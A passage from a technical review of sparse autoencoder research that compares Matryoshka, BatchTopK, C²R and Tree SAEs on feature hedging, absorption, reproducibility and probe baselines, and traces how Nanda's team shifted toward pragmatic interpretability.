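Interpretability seems to depend on the group. Peter and Søgaard asked a language model to predict latents' activations from written descriptions. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.74 for the innermost group of their Matryoshka SAE and 0.57 for its full dictionary. A plain TopK SAE did better overall. They trained on only 50 million tokens. The December forum post also reported that early groups were slightly more interpretable than comparable BatchTopK SAEs and later groups slightly less so, but the differences were small enough to be noise.

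Training with five sizes took about 50% longer, but still less time than training five separate SAEs would. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't ensure that a second training run will find the same latents.

### Feature hedging

The main criticism of Matryoshka SAEs began in the comments under Nabeshima's post. In the artificial test, the parent latents contained small amounts of their children, even when every batch included every possible size. One commenter trained an SAE with a single latent on similar data, expecting it to learn the parent feature cleanly, but it learned the parent mixed with weaker versions of the children. If a narrow SAE can't represent a general feature correctly, forcing the first part of a larger SAE to act like a narrow one will not fully solve the problem.

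Another participant wondered whether this was a mistake. If a general feature usually appears with one of two specific ones, the activations form three clusters that point in similar directions, and a latent for "any of these" might reasonably tilt towards all of them. The reply was that the true features are known in the artificial case, and an SAE that can't recover them there is hard to trust on a real language model. A slight tilt may be harmless for someone who only wants to detect punctuation, but not for someone who wants to remove punctuation without affecting commas' other properties.

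*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), another MATS project, named the problem and studied its causes. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrow SAEs, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to use few latents and gets worse in wide ones. Hedging requires only that features be correlated, not that they form a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can sometimes prevent hedging when the correlation is positive and mild, but not when one feature implies the other. In the comma example, the p latent already fires on every comma, so tilting it towards c adds no activations to penalize.

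To look for hedging in language models, the team took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had partly represented features that had no latent of their own, their decoder directions should shift once the new latents represent those features. The team measured how much of each shift lay along the new latents' directions and subtracted the amount expected by chance. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took over part of an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

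The smallest size in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma SAEs, 2,048 latents, is well within the range where hedging was severe. Chanin and colleagues infer from this, and from artificial data, that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They did not report the same measurement for Matryoshka SAEs, so how much hedging increases in real ones is uncertain.

### Weighting the levels

The proposed remedy, the balance Matryoshka SAE, multiplies the loss at each size by a weight βₘ. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to 0 gives a standard SAE. The idea is that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weights could make the two cancel.

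The comma example shows part of the trade-off. The best tilt is 17 degrees when only the first latent's error counts. Adding the error of the full two-latent SAE with equal weight, while keeping L0 at 0.5, reduces the best tilt to about 9 degrees. Reducing the first latent's weight to 0.25 lowers it further, to about 4 degrees. But this also shrinks the extra error from absorption from 0.1 to 0.025, so the loss discourages absorption less.

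In an artificial test with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave a nearly perfect SAE. The team started this SAE from the correct solution, so the test shows whether training preserves the right latents, not whether it finds them.

On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five sizes from 128 to 32,768 latents and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiplier of 0.75, the innermost level counts about a third as much as the outermost. Over ten training runs per setting, multipliers around 0.75 beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption stayed low. But spurious correlation removal improved with higher multipliers. They could not explain why it differed from targeted probe perturbation, since the two concept-removal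 tests are supposed to measure much the same thing.

Bussmann and colleagues had tried weighting each level in proportion to the number of latents it added. This improved downstream loss but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal, and they decided against it. Their result conflicts with the hedging paper less than it seems to, because spurious correlation removal favoured more equal weights there too. The best weights therefore depend partly on which test matters to the user. They may also depend on the level sizes, because an inner level of 128 latents should hedge more than one of 2,048, so reducing its weight should help more.

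No single weight per level can suit every latent, because features differ in how often they occur. Chanin and colleagues tested this by making the three children in their artificial test occur 2%, 20% and 50% of the time when the parent was present. Even at the best weight they found, about 0.17, the parent latent mixed in some of the most common child, and the rarest child absorbed some of the parent. They suggested learning a separate balance for each latent, but left that to future work.

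## Where do the two methods stand in 2026?

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used a Matryoshka loss for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, but paired it with JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK. The release covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Its dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million latents. Early latents fire much more often than late ones, as expected with a nested loss, though the order isn't strict. An extra penalty on frequent latents removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Nanda had included such latents in a list of problems in February 2025.

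BatchTopK has a smaller role. Some later papers label these SAEs BatchTopK, but McDougall and colleagues state that they released only JumpReLU SAEs. Their appendix adds that they typically train models spanning several layers with BatchTopK, then convert them to JumpReLU by giving each latent its own threshold. Some of the released multi-layer models may therefore have started as BatchTopK models. They use BatchTopK for speed, because it fixes the number of active latents per batch in advance, which lets Google's TPU chips run code built for exactly that number.

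The team clearly thought the nested loss was worth including, but published no comparison of SAEs trained with and without it. McDougall and colleagues also list feature splitting as an open problem they hope others will study, and ask whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve it.

### Tests on artificial data

SAEs are hard to compare on real language models because nobody knows the true features and SAEBench scores vary considerably between training runs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids both problems by generating activations from 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can occur only if its parent does. Some features tend to occur together, and some are far more common than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million of these activations,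 with five runs at each L0 from 15 to 45.

Matryoshka SAEs, built on BatchTopK as in the original paper, were the best at finding the true features but among the worse at reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature nearest its decoder direction and measured how well it detected that feature using F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most occurrences of the feature and rarely fires otherwise. Matryoshka SAEs peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored almost the same as each other at L0s of 20 and 25. Matryoshka's advantage largely held when the correlations or the depth of the trees changed, but it shrank at low L0, apparently because many latents died.

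This is stronger evidence for Matryoshka training than most earlier results because it doesn't rely on indirect scores. The setting still favours the method, since all the features are linear directions and they form the kind of hierarchy that nesting is meant to handle.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got a very different result on artificial data with 3,200 independent features in only 100 dimensions, no hierarchy, and about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

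Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on each token leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That would count against BatchTopK, which was designed to relax the limit. But the data also suit TopK unusually well. Because the features are equally common, the number active on a token is usually within four or five of 20, so a fixed k is nearly right.

The space is also very crowded. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. If 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, the latent for an absent feature will pick up interference of roughly √(20/100), or 0.45. The same estimate gives 0.21 for SynthSAEBench, which has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, and 0.29 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, if 200 features are active. Real models may therefore lie between the two tests, and it would be useful to know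 at what level of interference BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs start to fail.

### Rivals on real language models

Matryoshka SAEs now have competitors that aim at the same problems. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, leave the dictionary flat and add a penalty on pairs of latents that point in similar directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

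K is the number of latents, and Zᵢ is the list of latent i's values across a batch. Latent j(i) is the one whose decoder direction is most similar to latent i's, and ρᵢ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if that cosine is negative.

The earlier comma example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that in a batch of 100 tokens, 30 are punctuation other than commas and 10 are commas. The faithful latents, p and c, are perpendicular, so ρ is zero and so is their penalty. The absorbing latents point along p and p + c, so ρ² is 0.5 and their penalty is half of √30 + √20, or about 5. An L1 penalty encourages absorption because it is lower for the absorbing pair (about 44) than for the faithful pair (50).

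Jin and colleagues compared C²R, which is built on BatchTopK, with the alternatives on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The first three rows below are averages over five training runs.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| Similarity between latents (lower is better) | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.099 |
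| How well the model's predictions survive reconstruction (higher is better) | 0.9621 | 0.9597 | 0.9628 |
| Spurious correlation removal (higher is better) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.105 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (higher is better) | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.023 |

Jin and colleagues treat Matryoshka SAEs separately because they reconstruct less well, and describe C²R as the best of the methods without this weakness. But the gap in the third row is only 0.0031 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and at layer 20 Matryoshka and C²R tie, slightly ahead of BatchTopK. Jin and colleagues also write that C²R had the lowest absorption in the repeated runs, but their figures show that Matryoshka's was clearly lower. C²R is much better at keeping latents distinct, but anyone who mainly wants to avoid absorption or remove a concept cleanly still has reason to choose Matryoshka.

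The results from larger models are mixed. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, absorption was 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.035 for Matryoshka and 0.041 for C²R. On Qwen3-8B, it was only 0.007 for BatchTopK, which left little for either alternative to reduce. The benefit of nesting evidently depends on the language model, which is a reason to be careful with results that come mostly from Gemma 2 2B.

A second competitor, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. A Matryoshka SAE learns general and specific latents but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by looking for latents that fire only when another does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues show how this can go wrong. One of their latents fires on time expressions such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on political words, so a latent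 for "Republican" and "Democrat" looks like its child. They found a similar mismatch in a Matryoshka SAE.

In a Tree SAE, each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. Training uses the same kind of nested reconstruction loss as a Matryoshka SAE and periodically moves dead latents to new parents. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and did slightly worse on composition. They reconstructed activations better and found many more parent–child pairs related in meaning, but they also had more dead latents. The Matryoshka SAEs in this test used TopK instead of BatchTopK, so the comparison gives evidence about nesting but not about the exact method Bussmann and colleagues proposed.

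*HiPACE* adds a theoretical worry about the opposite error, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose k related concepts are active, each made of a shared direction plus its own perpendicular part of length α. Using one latent for each concept costs λk in sparsity penalty. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The second option is cheaper once

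$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two active concepts, that means λ must be at least 2α². But if the innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE already supplies the shared direction, each specific latent adds λ to the loss and removes only α², so the SAE should drop it once λ exceeds α². In principle, Matryoshka training could therefore make an SAE lose specific detail at a lower λ. This is consistent with the low absorption scores of Matryoshka SAEs, which measure whether general latents have gaps. But this effect hasn't been demonstrated, because the main experiments on a real model used ordinary TopK SAEs, and BatchTopK has no λ.

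### How reproducible are the latents?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied how much training data SAEs need. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the 500-million-token result, even with 5 million tokens. Absorption scores were often better with less data, and most other SAEBench scores varied without a clear trend.

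Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the full-data SAE, with cosine similarities above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU, it was 28% and 47%. The BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs seem to have had different dictionary sizes, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor ReLU. But the results do show that two BatchTopK SAEs can get similar scores while having mostly different latents.

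The true level of agreement may be even lower. In two of the three ReLU pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, which would make agreement easier.

In comparisons of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, short training runs are less of a problem for average scores than they might appear. But a researcher who wants to draw conclusions from one particular latent needs more data and should check that the latent appears again in a second run.

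### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

A better SAE is only useful if it does something better than the alternatives. The usual alternative is a linear probe trained on labelled examples of a concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, tested SAE-based probes on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on situations where SAEs should have an advantage, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. The SAE-based probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method each time brought no consistent improvement. Most of these tests used JumpReLU SAEs from the first Gemma Scope release.

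Nanda's team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs, though training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs were again JumpReLU SAEs, so the experiment didn't test BatchTopK or nesting.

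SynthSAEBench suggests that Matryoshka training can't close the rest of the gap with supervised probes. Even on data that meets all of the SAE's assumptions, the probes reached an average F1 of 0.97, while Matryoshka's best was 0.88. Probes have the advantage of labels, but someone who already has labels can use them to train a probe.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether good scores show that an SAE has learned anything. They compared trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs with versions that had part of the network frozen at random values. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Their strongest baseline lets each decoder direction move during training, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. This baseline scored slightly below fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69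 against 0.72), and slightly above them on a test of editing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72).

This baseline is only partly random. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so it has plenty of room to learn, and the encoder is also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for JumpReLU, and BatchTopK's editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Sparse probing scores barely changed. At an L0 of 225, a BatchTopK SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often track the concept by chance.

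Sparse probing is therefore weak evidence for any SAE, including the Matryoshka SAEs that did well on it. The real-model experiments left out Matryoshka SAEs, and the four main measures didn't include absorption, where nesting helps most. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs.

The best reply from people who still build on SAEs is that these tests measure the wrong use. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that a probe needs someone to name the concept first, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for. This distinction explains much of the evidence, since the negative results mostly concern known concepts, such as harmful intent. The DeepMind team found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing problems in datasets,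 and the BatchTopK crosscoder described earlier found differences between a base and a chat model without anyone labelling them. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also uncover flaws in datasets. The random baselines show that a readable description of a latent proves little, so a claimed discovery needs a further test, such as whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour.

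Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a different reason to keep working on SAEs. They argue that because SAEs fail even on artificial data where every feature is a straight direction, the problem is in the architectures and their training, and better ones are worth looking for. Their results show that SAEs have room to improve, but can't show that improvement would be enough on real models, where some features may not be straight directions.

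### Nanda's position after February 2025

The negative results of March 2025 led Nanda's team to stop prioritising fundamental SAE research, though it kept SAEs as a tool. The team thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but did not consider them useless.

By August 2025, when Nanda invited applications for another round of MATS, he was more positive about the technical problems, writing that follow-up work had "(mostly) fixed" some basic issues with SAEs. He also warned applicants that it was easy to waste effort on SAEs. The two views are compatible because an SAE with fewer gaps in its latents can still be the wrong tool for a given job.

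The Gemma Scope 2 team used Matryoshka training in a large public release, but McDougall and colleagues, who include Nanda, write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They would prefer people to use SAEs to debug strange model behaviour or trace computations across layers. They also ask for tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

Nanda and his team explained the wider reasoning in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025. They had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, using measurable tasks to check whether a method was helping. They advised researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting or probes, and to try more complicated ones when those fall short.
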